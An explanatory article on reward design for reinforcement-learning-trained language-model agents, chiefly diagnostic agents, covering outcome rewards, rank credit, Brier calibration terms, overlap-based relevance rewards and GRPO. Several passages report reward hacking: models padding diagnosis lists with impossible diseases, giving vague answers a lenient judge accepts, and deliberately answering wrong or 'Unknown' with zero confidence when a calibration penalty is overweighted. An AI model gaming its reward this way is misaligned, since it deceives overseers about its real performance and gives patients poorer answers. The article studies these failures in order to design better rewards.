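# Reward design for multi-turn language-model agents: weighing correct answers, relevant actions and interaction length

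## Agents that gather information before they answer, and how reinforcement learning trains them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer. The actions may be questions to a user, orders for laboratory tests, search queries or calls to other software. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

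The simplest reward, called the outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A fuller version adds a relevance reward, which scores the actions along the way, and a turn penalty, which lowers the total as the interaction gets longer. The designer multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results. The parts can conflict, because an agent can save turns by guessing, and a diagnostic agent can earn relevance points by ordering tests that the patient doesn't need. Researchers have developed this kind of reward most fully for medical diagnosis.

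### One patient

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train DiagAgent, a diagnostic agent. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, they describe how it handled a patient with nausea, diarrhoea, loss of appetite and abdominal pain that had moved to the lower right side. DiagAgent ranked appendicitis as the most likely cause and ordered a complete blood count, which showed a high level of neutrophils, the white blood cells that rise in infection and inflammation. It then ordered a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, which showed a swollen, fluid-filled appendix with inflamed fat around it, and diagnosed acute appendicitis.

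Each order and its result make up one turn. The agent commits when it stops gathering information and gives its diagnosis. The whole interaction, from complaint to diagnosis, is a rollout.

The agent could have committed to a diagnosis after the blood count, but many infections raise neutrophils. It could also have continued after the CT scan with an ultrasound and a urine test. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) explains that stopping early can miss a serious disease, while stopping late wastes tests and may expose the patient to avoidable procedures. Further results do not always help, even when getting them has no downside. On Wu and Rus's benchmark of 1,834 emergency-department episodes of abdominal pain, a 7-billion-parameter model misdiagnosed 28.3% of cases from the history alone and 34.3% after the full workup. The increase probably reflects how badly a small model uses a long list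 of results, so it is weak evidence about the value of the tests.

Appendicitis is a short case, but cases in the *TrustMed-RL* (2026) environment typically take 20 to 30 decisions. The agent can choose among 21 physical examinations, 42 diagnostic tests and eight specialist departments. It can also end the case by handing it to a human.

### The task as a decision process under partial observation

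The standard formal description of this task is a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state that the agent cannot see, here the patient's actual disease. The agent receives an observation that carries partial information about the state, takes an action, and receives another observation in reply. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a compact notation. At turn t the agent has the history

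hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a an action, and it draws its next action from a probability distribution over actions given that history, aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ). The distribution π is the policy, and in this setting the policy is the language model itself. Since the state is out of sight, everything the agent can use must be in the history.

For the appendicitis patient, o₁ is the complaint, a₁ is the order for a blood count, o₂ is its result, and so on. *Agent Lightning* (2025) defines one action as the entire text the model produces in one call, so a paragraph of reasoning that ends in a test order is one action. The process stops when the agent takes the action of giving a diagnosis or reaches a limit on turns.

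During training, something has to supply results for the tests the agent requests, but hospital records contain results only for tests that doctors ordered. Wu and Rus accept this limit. Their environment returns a "no recorded result" marker where the record is empty, and they describe it as a logged benchmark, not a simulator of alternative decisions. Qiu and colleagues instead trained a second language model on 114,239 patient records to write a plausible result for any test the agent requests. This simulator receives the patient's background and the final diagnosis, which is withheld from the agent. If the patient has appendicitis, for example, the simulator needs the diagnosis to write a CT result that fits it, while the agent must still infer it. The drawback is that the agent learns from results a model made up.

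Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, used a third approach. They built small artificial cases in which every finding is either present or absent and fixed in advance. Because they set all the probabilities and costs, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions. They also derived an exact rule for when to commit, under which the agent stops once no remaining question is expected to improve the decision by more than that question's cost.

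Ordinary preference training of a chat model has no such stopping decision. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats it as a one-step process with one prompt, one response and one score. Search and coding agents, however, share the longer, multi-step structure. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, and repeats until it answers or uses up its budget of actions. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) models tool-calling and coding agents as the same kind of partially observed process, with a single reward at the end for success.

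| | Diagnosis | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | the disease | the correct answer | whether the code change is correct |
| First observation | complaint and history | the question | the reported fault |
| Action | order a test | send a query | run a command or edit a file |
| Reply | test result | retrieved passages | the command's output |
| Commit | give the diagnosis | give the answer | submit the change |

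The comparison fits coding least well. A blood test mainly provides information about the patient, but an edit changes the code being investigated, so a coding agent that keeps working may fix its answer or break it.

### Why recorded cases do not directly teach stopping

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains an agent to reproduce recorded transcripts word by word, takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that it can teach the format of actions, clinical protocols and what a good conversation looks like. However, it does not directly optimise the choice between asking for more information and committing to an answer. If a doctor in a transcript stopped after the third test, the model learns to stop after third tests that look similar. Training does not compare that choice with stopping after the second or fourth test, because the transcript has no data on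 how those alternatives would have turned out.

Imitation is also difficult when the person or program that produced the transcript had information the agent will lack. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of a corridor with a goal at one end. An expert who can see the goal walks straight to it, and a student who can see only a few steps tries to copy the expert. From the middle of the corridor, the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to go each way with equal probability. The sensible policy for the student is to walk to one end, look, and turn back if the goal isn't there, but the expert never needed to do that. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that plain imitation is suboptimal because no demonstration contains the exploratory behaviour.

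Diagnostic transcripts can have this defect because of how they are made. Qiu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each hospital record as a step-by-step workup, keeping the tests most informative about the final diagnosis and dropping routine ones. The model was given the diagnosis, so it selected the tests with hindsight. The order of the tests and their results came from real records, which limits the problem.

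Their comparison of the two training methods is consistent with this account. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full set of transcripts reached 45.33% diagnostic accuracy and used 7.98 turns on average. The same starting model, trained with a short supervised phase and then reinforcement learning, reached 61.47% in 5.45 turns. Training longer on the transcripts did not close the gap, since performance levelled off after the third pass. Familiarity with the simulator may explain some of the difference, because both models were tested in the simulator where only the reinforcement-learning model had practised.

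Imitation can teach an agent when to stop if someone marks the right stopping points. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed this for coding agents in *Done, But Still Working*. Fine-tuning an agent on its own complete runs raised cost by 9.0%. They then cut the runs at the point where the agent's own tests had passed twice on the same code, and trained it to submit there. Averaged over six training runs, cost fell by 30.0% and the share of solved tasks fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the true loss could be larger. When the stop labels were placed at random, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. Labels based on the benchmark's hidden tests also failed, because the agent could not tell from its history when those tests would pass. A useful stop label therefore has to depend on evidence the agent can see. A coding agent can get that evidence from its own tests. Diagnosis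 has no obvious equivalent, which is much of the reason for letting the agent try different stopping points and scoring the results.

### What a supervised warm-up is for

Reinforcement learning needs usable attempts to score, but a model fresh from general training may write test orders that the simulator cannot parse, or commit to an answer almost at once. Many developers therefore begin with a warm-up, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on good transcripts. Qiu and colleagues used 1,000 hand-picked cases, which they said were meant to teach well-formed responses. The warm-up also taught their 7-billion-parameter model to investigate before answering, though not yet to stop in good time. Its average number of turns rose from 1.97 to 8.36, and its accuracy rose from 16.93% to 36.13%.

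The warm-up also determines which behaviours reinforcement learning can strengthen. Murphy and Saenz, whose warm-ups used 800 simulated transcripts, tested this by removing every high-risk case from one warm-up. The resulting model never chose emergency treatment in the sampled rollouts, and a reward cannot make an action more likely if the action never occurs. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, emergency treatment appeared in 21% of rollouts. Even then, later reinforcement learning did not make the correct high-risk procedure reliable, so occasional occurrence is necessary but not sufficient.

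Some agents do not need this stage. Jin and colleagues instead used a prompt to tell the model how to mark its reasoning, queries and answer. They did not reward the model for following this format because it already did.

### Group relative policy optimization, step by step

Most of this work trains agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Its widely used predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from a given situation. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several attempts at the same case.

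1. Take one starting case and let the current model run it several times. Random sampling makes the rollouts differ. Qiu and colleagues used five per case, Murphy and Saenz eight, and *DeepSeekMath* 64.
2. Give each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each rᵢ.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
5. Change the model so that the text in rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The change applies only to tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the agent itself produced.

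Suppose the model works up the appendicitis patient four times, and the reward is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, which leaves deviations of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it computes the variance gets a standard deviation of 0.577 and advantages of about ±0.87, with the same signs and proportions.)

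In this basic form, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose the first rollout ordered the blood count and the CT scan, and the fourth ordered both plus a pointless chest X-ray. The update encourages the X-ray in the fourth rollout as much as the CT scan. If the third rollout ordered the right tests but misread them, the update discourages those orders along with the wrong conclusion. Such errors partly cancel over many cases, but a reward on the final answer alone still teaches only imprecisely which tests were worth ordering. This is the main argument for a relevance reward. When the reward has several parts, GRPO normalises their combined score, which can change how much each part affects training.

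If all four rollouts fail, every score is 0, so every deviation and every advantage is also zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the same happens when all of them succeed, and that either way the reward contributes nothing to the update. All-fail groups, in which every final answer is wrong, are another reason for a warm-up. If the model gets a case right 5% of the time, eight independent rollouts all fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At a 35% success rate, that probability drops to about 3%.

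Step 5 singles out the agent's own tokens, which make up its reasoning and test orders, because the transcript of a rollout also contains replies from the simulator or search engine. Jin and colleagues mark each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from a retrieved passage, and compute the update only over tokens marked 1. Without this mask, training would push the model to make passages it did not write more or less probable, and they report that masking stabilises training. *CriticSearch* (2025) likewise trains only on the reasoning, the queries and the final answer. The agent still reads the replies, and its later choices depend on them.

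The algorithm also keeps each update small in two ways. It compares each token's probability under the new and old versions of the model and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1, which limits how far a single group can move the policy. It also adds a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.

### Training reward, evaluation measure and purpose

The training reward, the evaluation measure and the agent's purpose are easy to confuse. The training reward is the number used in step 2. The evaluation measure is the number that researchers report on cases held back from training. The purpose is what people want from the agent, which for a patient is roughly the right diagnosis, made soon and without needless procedures.

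The training reward can rise while the evaluation measure falls. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To guard against being misled by this, Murphy and Saenz keep the two measures separate. In some of their experiments, the training reward includes extra credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient. Such extra reward, used only in training to guide learning, is called shaping. Their evaluation leaves it out and scores only the value of the final action minus 0.03 per question, so an agent that had just learned to collect the extra credit would gain nothing. They say they chose those values by hand and do not claim to estimate clinical outcomes, so a high score is evidence about learning but not about patient care.

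Qiu and colleagues trained their agent on a reward that was a weighted sum of scores for diagnosis, examinations and turns. Two of their main evaluation measures, diagnostic accuracy and overlap with a reference list of examinations, closely resemble parts of that reward, so good results on them are partly to be expected. They therefore added a more independent check, using 3,318 weighted criteria that physicians wrote for 399 cases. In one case, a patient had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and unstable circulation. The agent ordered a pregnancy hormone test and a pelvic ultrasound and reached the right diagnosis, which earns the full outcome reward. But it failed the criteria with the highest weights, which called for emergency resuscitation and for alerting the surgical team. Qiu and colleagues reply, fairly, that they did not train the agent to handle treatment, but the case shows that a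 correct diagnosis can fall far short of what a patient needs.

An evaluation measure can also fail to measure what it is meant to. Yang and colleagues found that their original scoring left out edits that an agent had already staged in the version-control system, so some finished work counted as empty. This understated some models' success rates by up to 7 percentage points.

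## Correctness of the final answer: what counts as right and how it is scored

To compute an outcome reward, a program compares the agent's answer, usually a few words of free text, with the recorded one. Exact match gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. It takes little compute, is hard to exploit, and works well enough for trivia questions with short answers, where Search-R1 uses it. But in diagnosis, it gives 0 to "heart attack" when the recorded answer is the synonym "myocardial infarction". Some developers therefore give partial credit for similar wording, as in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025).

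A judge, meaning a language model that reads both diagnoses and decides whether they name the same disease, handles synonyms better, but the score then depends on which judge the designer picked. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had three judges mark the same DiagAgent answers to 110 English-language pathology cases. The judges found the correct diagnosis on DiagAgent's list of candidates in 65.5%, 53.6% and 44.5% of cases. On 50 cases, agreement between judges and a human expert was substantial but incomplete, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.72 for lists and 0.65 for final diagnoses. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge used in training with a 7-billion-parameter one nearly halved the cost of judging but led to miscounted positions and wrong verdicts.

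Neither method distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess or a harmless error from a fatal one, and neither accounts for the agent's confidence. Credit by rank can reward near misses, a utility table can reflect how harmful each error is, and confidence needs a separate term in the reward.

### Credit by rank in a list

Hua and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. In the first stage, the model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, lists up to ten possible diagnoses with the most likely first, and requests further stains or molecular tests. In the second stage, it reads the results and gives a final diagnosis. They trained on the two stages as separate prompts, so the model never had to choose when to stop. Their results therefore provide evidence about how to score answers, but not about when a model should stop.

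If the true diagnosis is at position i in a list of n, the diagnostic reward is

R = exp(−i/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−n/τ)],

and it is 0 if the truth is missing from the list. The parameter τ sets how steeply credit falls with rank. For a three-item list at τ = 0.8, the three exponentials are 0.287, 0.082 and 0.024, which add up to 0.392. A true diagnosis in first place therefore earns 0.287/0.392 = 0.73, and one in second place earns 0.21. At τ = 1.5, the exponentials are 0.513, 0.264 and 0.135, and the credit is more even.

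| Position of the true diagnosis | Reward at τ = 0.8 | Reward at τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second of three | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A list containing only the correct answer earns 1 for any τ. Hua and colleagues prove that the reward rises when the correct answer moves up a list of fixed length, or when the list gets shorter and the answer keeps its position. They also show that the gain from shortening a list grows with τ, so they use τ = 0.8 in the first stage, where they want a broad list, and τ = 1.5 in the second, where they want the model to commit to an answer.

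### Does the reward favour a broad list?

The formula does not ensure the first of these aims. Suppose the agent gives three diseases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Naming only the first gives an expected reward of 0.50, while naming all three in order gives 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.44 at τ = 0.8 and 0.40 at τ = 1.5.

The same holds for any probabilities. The credits for the positions in a list always add up to 1, so the expected diagnostic reward is a weighted average of the listed diseases' probabilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. Naming only the most likely disease therefore always maximises the expected reward. Lowering τ reduces the loss from giving a longer list but never makes a longer list better than naming that disease alone.

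The trained models nevertheless produced long lists, as the ablation shows.

| Diagnostic reward in training | Truth on the first-stage list | Final diagnosis correct | Average length of first-stage list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the truth anywhere on the list | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 in both stages | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 in both stages | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

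One likely reason is that the model is prompted to list all the plausible diagnoses, and the reward barely penalizes the last few. When the correct diagnosis is ranked first and τ = 0.8, adding a second entry lowers the reward by 0.22, but adding a ninth lowers it by only about 0.00002. Unless the rollouts in a group tie on everything else, larger differences in reward will outweigh that penalty.

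The full reward also includes a 0.1 bonus for requesting tests that can tell the listed diseases apart. A one-item list leaves nothing to tell apart, so the judge may withhold the bonus. In the example above, listing all three diseases at τ = 0.8 loses 0.06, which is less than the bonus. So any incentive to list more than one disease comes from the test bonus, not the rank formula.

The first row fits this interpretation. When the correct answer earns the same reward anywhere on the list, adding entries can only help, and the model listed nearly the maximum of ten. Hua and colleagues describe this binary reward as the limit of their formula as τ approaches 0, but that limit would give credit only when the correct answer is in first place.

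The combined schedule in the last row gave the best final diagnoses, by almost 6 percentage points. Hua and colleagues attribute this to broad exploration followed by focus. But the last two rows differ only in the first-stage τ, and lowering it raised the share of cases with the correct diagnosis on the list by 7.6 percentage points while adding only 0.14 entries to the average list, so breadth can hardly account for the improvement. They report no spread across repeated training runs, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

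The training as a whole helped. After reinforcement learning, the model listed the true diagnosis in 64.8% of cases and gave a correct final diagnosis in 38.2%, compared with 49.6% and 30.1% for a model of the same size fine-tuned on worked examples. Its lists were about as good as those of QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model more than four times its size, which scored 63.6%. Its final diagnoses were clearly worse than QwQ-32B's, which were correct in 48.2% of cases.

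A designer who wants a broad list can fix its length and give credit for every correct entry. If only one disease can be correct, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of the listed diseases, so the best list of three contains the three most likely diseases. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on DDXPlus, a set of diagnostic cases in which several diagnoses can count as correct. Its sets of three contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 for a model that was trained on single answers and answered three times. But its top answer was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the other model.

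### Vague diagnoses and padded lists

A judge can also reward uninformative answers. Hua and colleagues found that their judge favoured vague diagnoses, which match many diseases. The rank formula makes this worse, because the best single answer is the vaguest one that the judge will accept. For example, if an agent assigns a 20% probability to each of four kinds of metastatic cancer, naming one of them has an expected reward of 0.20, but answering "metastatic cancer" has an expected reward of 0.80 if the judge accepts it.

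They also found that models added rare diseases to every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. The rank formula gives very little reward for a correct answer near the end of a list, but GRPO can magnify that reward. If one rollout in a group of four earns a tiny reward and the other three earn nothing, dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had earned a full point.

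Their two countermeasures are extra instructions to the judge:

- **Conflict detection.** The judge looks for candidates that contradict the true diagnosis or basic medical knowledge, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, and for diseases that do not exist.
- **Negative anchors.** The judge also receives the differential diagnosis from the original case report, which lists diseases that resemble the true one but are wrong. If a candidate matches most of them, the judge treats it as too vague to count.

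In either case, the list earns no diagnostic credit and the model loses a further 0.3. Both checks have gaps. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a reference differential, so the other 60% had no anchors. Conflict detection does not catch a rare disease that the patient could conceivably have. Hua and colleagues did not test training without the checks, so it is unknown how much they helped.

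One of their published cases shows that the habit persisted after training. A 96-year-old woman had a tumour on her eyelid, which turned out to be Kaposi sarcoma. The trained model listed ten candidate diagnoses, but Kaposi sarcoma was not among them. Eight began with "metastatic", including plain "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign. The model then requested the molecular techniques PCR and FISH without specifying what they should look for. The reply reported the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model made the right diagnosis. An outcome reward on the final answer gives this full credit, even though the model never specified a test for the virus.

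Scoring was also more lenient in evaluation than in training. The evaluation prompt told the judges to accept "a close approximation" of the true diagnosis and gave them no anchors, so some vague entries may have counted as hits. It is somewhat reassuring that the human expert found the true diagnosis on the trained model's list in 68% of the 50 cases.

### When some errors cost more than others

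The scores so far treat all wrong diagnoses as equally bad. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people usually regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. A utility table can express this difference by assigning a number to each combination of true state and chosen action. Murphy and Saenz score the agent's final action with a utility function of this kind, which they specify by hand.

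With two states and two actions, the table reduces to a threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set it out for an agent that can act or hold back. Acting when there is no problem costs c_FP, holding back when there is one costs c_FN, and p is the probability of a problem. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP and the expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN. Acting is better once p reaches

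p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In one example, the penalty is 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. The threshold is therefore 100/1,100, or about 9%, and the agent should offer support to any student whose risk of dropping out is higher. A right-or-wrong reward penalizes both errors equally, which raises the threshold to 50%, so an agent that learned from it would not offer support to a student with a 30% risk.

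With more than two actions, a cautious middle option can score well on average without any investigation. The following table is an invented example.

| Severity | Share of patients | Send home | Observe | Treat as emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 40% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| High | 10% | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An agent that asks nothing and observes every patient averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.73. An agent that asks four questions, with a penalty of 0.03 each, and always acts correctly averages 0.88. The first agent earns most of the available reward while giving every high-risk patient the wrong care. Murphy and Saenz warn of this kind of shortcut and report results for high-risk cases separately because an average can hide it.

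Utilities can also justify a broad list of diagnoses. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) scores a diagnostic agent by a loss that combines errors in the main diagnosis with a severity-weighted penalty for plausible diseases missing from the list. Under that loss, a dangerous disease can belong on the list even at a probability of 5%, which is never the case under Hua and colleagues' formula. However, someone has to choose the weights, and the optimal behaviour depends on them.

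### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not teach confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A right-or-wrong reward does not train calibration, because stated confidence does not affect the score, and a lucky guess earns the same 1 as a well-supported correct answer. Nor does it calibrate the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. *SanSi* (2026) points out that the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, and for this reason *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will produce overconfidence.

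The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The Brier score, the most common example, is the squared gap (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the ordinary reward:

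R = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the agent still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term lowered the error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%.

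If the Brier term is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong. With a weight of 2, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in a 3-billion-parameter model. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy was 9.6% with a weight of 2, compared with 21.0% for training on correctness alone. Some of their models learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence. When they used the Brier score with no reward for correctness, accuracy fell almost to zero.

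Agents that gather information may need this correction more than others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that web search made a 3-billion-parameter model more confident in its wrong answers. On one set of questions, its average confidence when wrong was 0.88 without search and 0.95 after reinforcement learning with search. The paper suggests that this happens because a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats whatever text it finds as support for its answer.

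Adding the Brier term at a weight of 1, which should be safe in theory, cut this agent's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.09 but also cut its accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues blame an overlap in the rewards, since correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. A related problem may be that, under the formula p², raising the chance of success on a hard question from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward.

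Their alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, and adjusts for confidence within those ranges. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5%, slightly above the original agent's, but the calibration error was still 0.30. An agent that used this confidence to decide when to commit to an answer would probably still stop too early on many questions.

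## Relevance measured against a reference list or by a judge

A relevance reward requires a standard for which tests or questions were worthwhile. The standard can be the list of tests that doctors ordered for the patient, a judge's opinion of each question, or a fixed rule, such as whether the patient could answer the question. A designer can also score an action by how much it reduces uncertainty, which requires neither a list nor a judge.

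### Four measures of overlap

Suppose the record of a patient with appendicitis lists five tests: a complete blood count, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), a urine test, an ultrasound and a CT scan. The agent orders a blood count, a CT scan and a chest X-ray. Two of its three tests are on the list, and the list and the agent's orders together contain six different tests.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
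|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the ordered tests that are on the list | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of the listed tests that the agent ordered | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| F1 | 2 × shared tests / (ordered tests + listed tests) | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Jaccard overlap | shared tests / all different tests in either set | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Neither precision nor recall makes a good reward on its own, because an agent can get perfect precision by ordering a single test that is likely to be on the reference list, and perfect recall by ordering every test. F1, which DiagAgent's reward uses, and Jaccard overlap both balance precision and recall. For any one patient they rank workups in the same order, since J = F1/(2 − F1), so the choice between them mainly affects the size of the reward.

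Both measures still favour some speculative ordering. In the example, one more listed test raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.67, and one more unlisted test lowers it to 0.44. The agent therefore gains on average from any further test with more than a 25% chance of being on the list. The calculation doesn't include the price of the test or whether its result could change the diagnosis.

### What a documented workup is

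*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds training cases from 2,896 published case reports. A language model extracted the opening information and the documented tests, a little over five per case, from each report. The environment returns the result when the agent requests a documented test, and "unavailable" when it requests anything else.

Such a list shows what one group of doctors did and chose to write down. It can include redundant tests and tests that guided treatment after the diagnosis was clear. It also omits many reasonable tests, because case reports concentrate on unusual or decisive findings and tend to skip routine tests. An agent that orders a sensible but undocumented test uses up a turn and gets no result or credit.

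Overlap with the list can therefore differ a good deal from clinical judgment. On a hard set of 300 rare-disease cases, OpenAI's o3-mini had a precision of 0.54, and an 8-billion-parameter model that Hsu and colleagues had fine-tuned had 0.51. A clinician reviewed both models' workups on 100 of these cases without knowing which model had produced which, and judged 48.3% of o3-mini's tests appropriate, compared with 66.5% of the fine-tuned model's. This is one person's opinion, but the gap is large and reverses the ranking by precision.

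Overlap is also a weak guide to diagnostic accuracy. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 82% of the hard cases correctly and o3-mini 67%, but their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.50.

### Crediting a test only if the diagnosis does not get worse

In an appendix added after publication, Hsu and colleagues report training a 27-billion-parameter agent, MedAction-RL, with GRPO. The agent can order one test per turn for up to eight turns, and it must state its current best diagnosis each turn. The outcome reward is 1 if a language model judges the final diagnosis correct, and 0 otherwise.

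They compared two test rewards. The first is plain Jaccard overlap with the documented tests. The second, the gated reward, credits a documented test only if the agent's stated diagnosis is no farther from the truth after the result than before it. They measure distance on PrimeKG, a knowledge graph that links diseases and other medical concepts, by counting the links on the shortest path between two diseases. The gated reward is

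(documented tests that pass the check) / (all different tests that are ordered or documented).

Suppose the agent in the example first suspects gastroenteritis, switches to kidney stones after the blood count, and settles on appendicitis after the CT scan. If kidney stones are farther from appendicitis on the graph than gastroenteritis is, the blood count gets no credit, and the test reward falls from 2/6 to 1/6.

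A test that leaves the distance unchanged still passes the check. If the check required an improvement, an agent that was right from the start could never earn credit for a test. Hsu and colleagues add that this requirement could encourage an agent to keep switching diagnoses in search of progress when it should commit to one.

The full reward is

R = R_diag + min(R_test, 0.4) − 0.02 × P_rep + 0.1 × R_format.

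R_format rewards output that the software can parse. P_rep penalizes repetition and was added because the agent sometimes ordered the same test again under a different name. A language model scores how much the ordered tests duplicate one another.

| Test reward in training | Accuracy on MedR-Bench | Accuracy on the hard set | Tests followed by a worse diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | not reported |
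| Jaccard overlap | 0.75 | 0.73 | 15.2% |
| Gated | 0.77 | 0.73 | 4.6% |

The supervised warm-up reached 0.55 on MedR-Bench, a public set of diagnostic cases. Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward added 14 percentage points, and a test reward added another 6 to 8. One likely reason for the further gain is that a test reward still distinguishes between rollouts when every rollout in a group fails and the outcome reward contributes nothing.

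The evidence does not show that the gated reward produces more accurate diagnoses than Jaccard overlap. The two tie on the hard set, and the 0.02 gap on MedR-Bench is smaller than the 0.024 standard deviation that Hsu and colleagues report for the gated agent over three runs.

The gate's clearer effect is on behaviour. Far fewer tests were followed by a worse diagnosis than with Jaccard overlap, but the share followed by a better one barely changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%. The share that left the diagnosis equally far from the truth rose from about 50% to 60%.

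An agent could pass the check on every test by repeating the same diagnosis, and these figures do not rule out that MedAction-RL learned to do this to some extent. Some improvement is also expected because the evaluation uses the same graph distance as the reward. Hsu and colleagues take the large unchanged share as a sign that the agent still has trouble interpreting results, but some of those tests may have confirmed a diagnosis that was already right.

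### Why cap the test reward?

Apart from the small format and repetition terms, a rollout with a wrong diagnosis earns at most 0.4 under the cap, while one with a correct diagnosis earns at least 1. Without the cap, a wrong diagnosis with perfect overlap would earn as much as a correct diagnosis with no overlap.

Multiplying the test reward by 0.4 would give the same protection, but it would change how much each test adds to the reward. If five tests are documented and the agent orders no others, the first two add 0.2 each under the cap and the other three add nothing, whereas each of the five adds 0.08 under the multiplier. The cap therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to order the first relevant tests, but no incentive to order the rest.

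Hsu and colleagues tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and caps of 0.2 and 0.4. The cap of 0.4 did best on MedR-Bench, though they give no figures for the others. They also report their main results on MedR-Bench, so the 0.77 may be slightly optimistic.

The cap also lets an agent order some unnecessary tests without lowering its reward. If an agent orders three of five documented tests, its overlap is 0.6. Adding two undocumented tests lowers the overlap to 3/7, or 0.43, but the capped reward stays at 0.4. Only the limit on turns and the repetition penalty then discourage extra tests.

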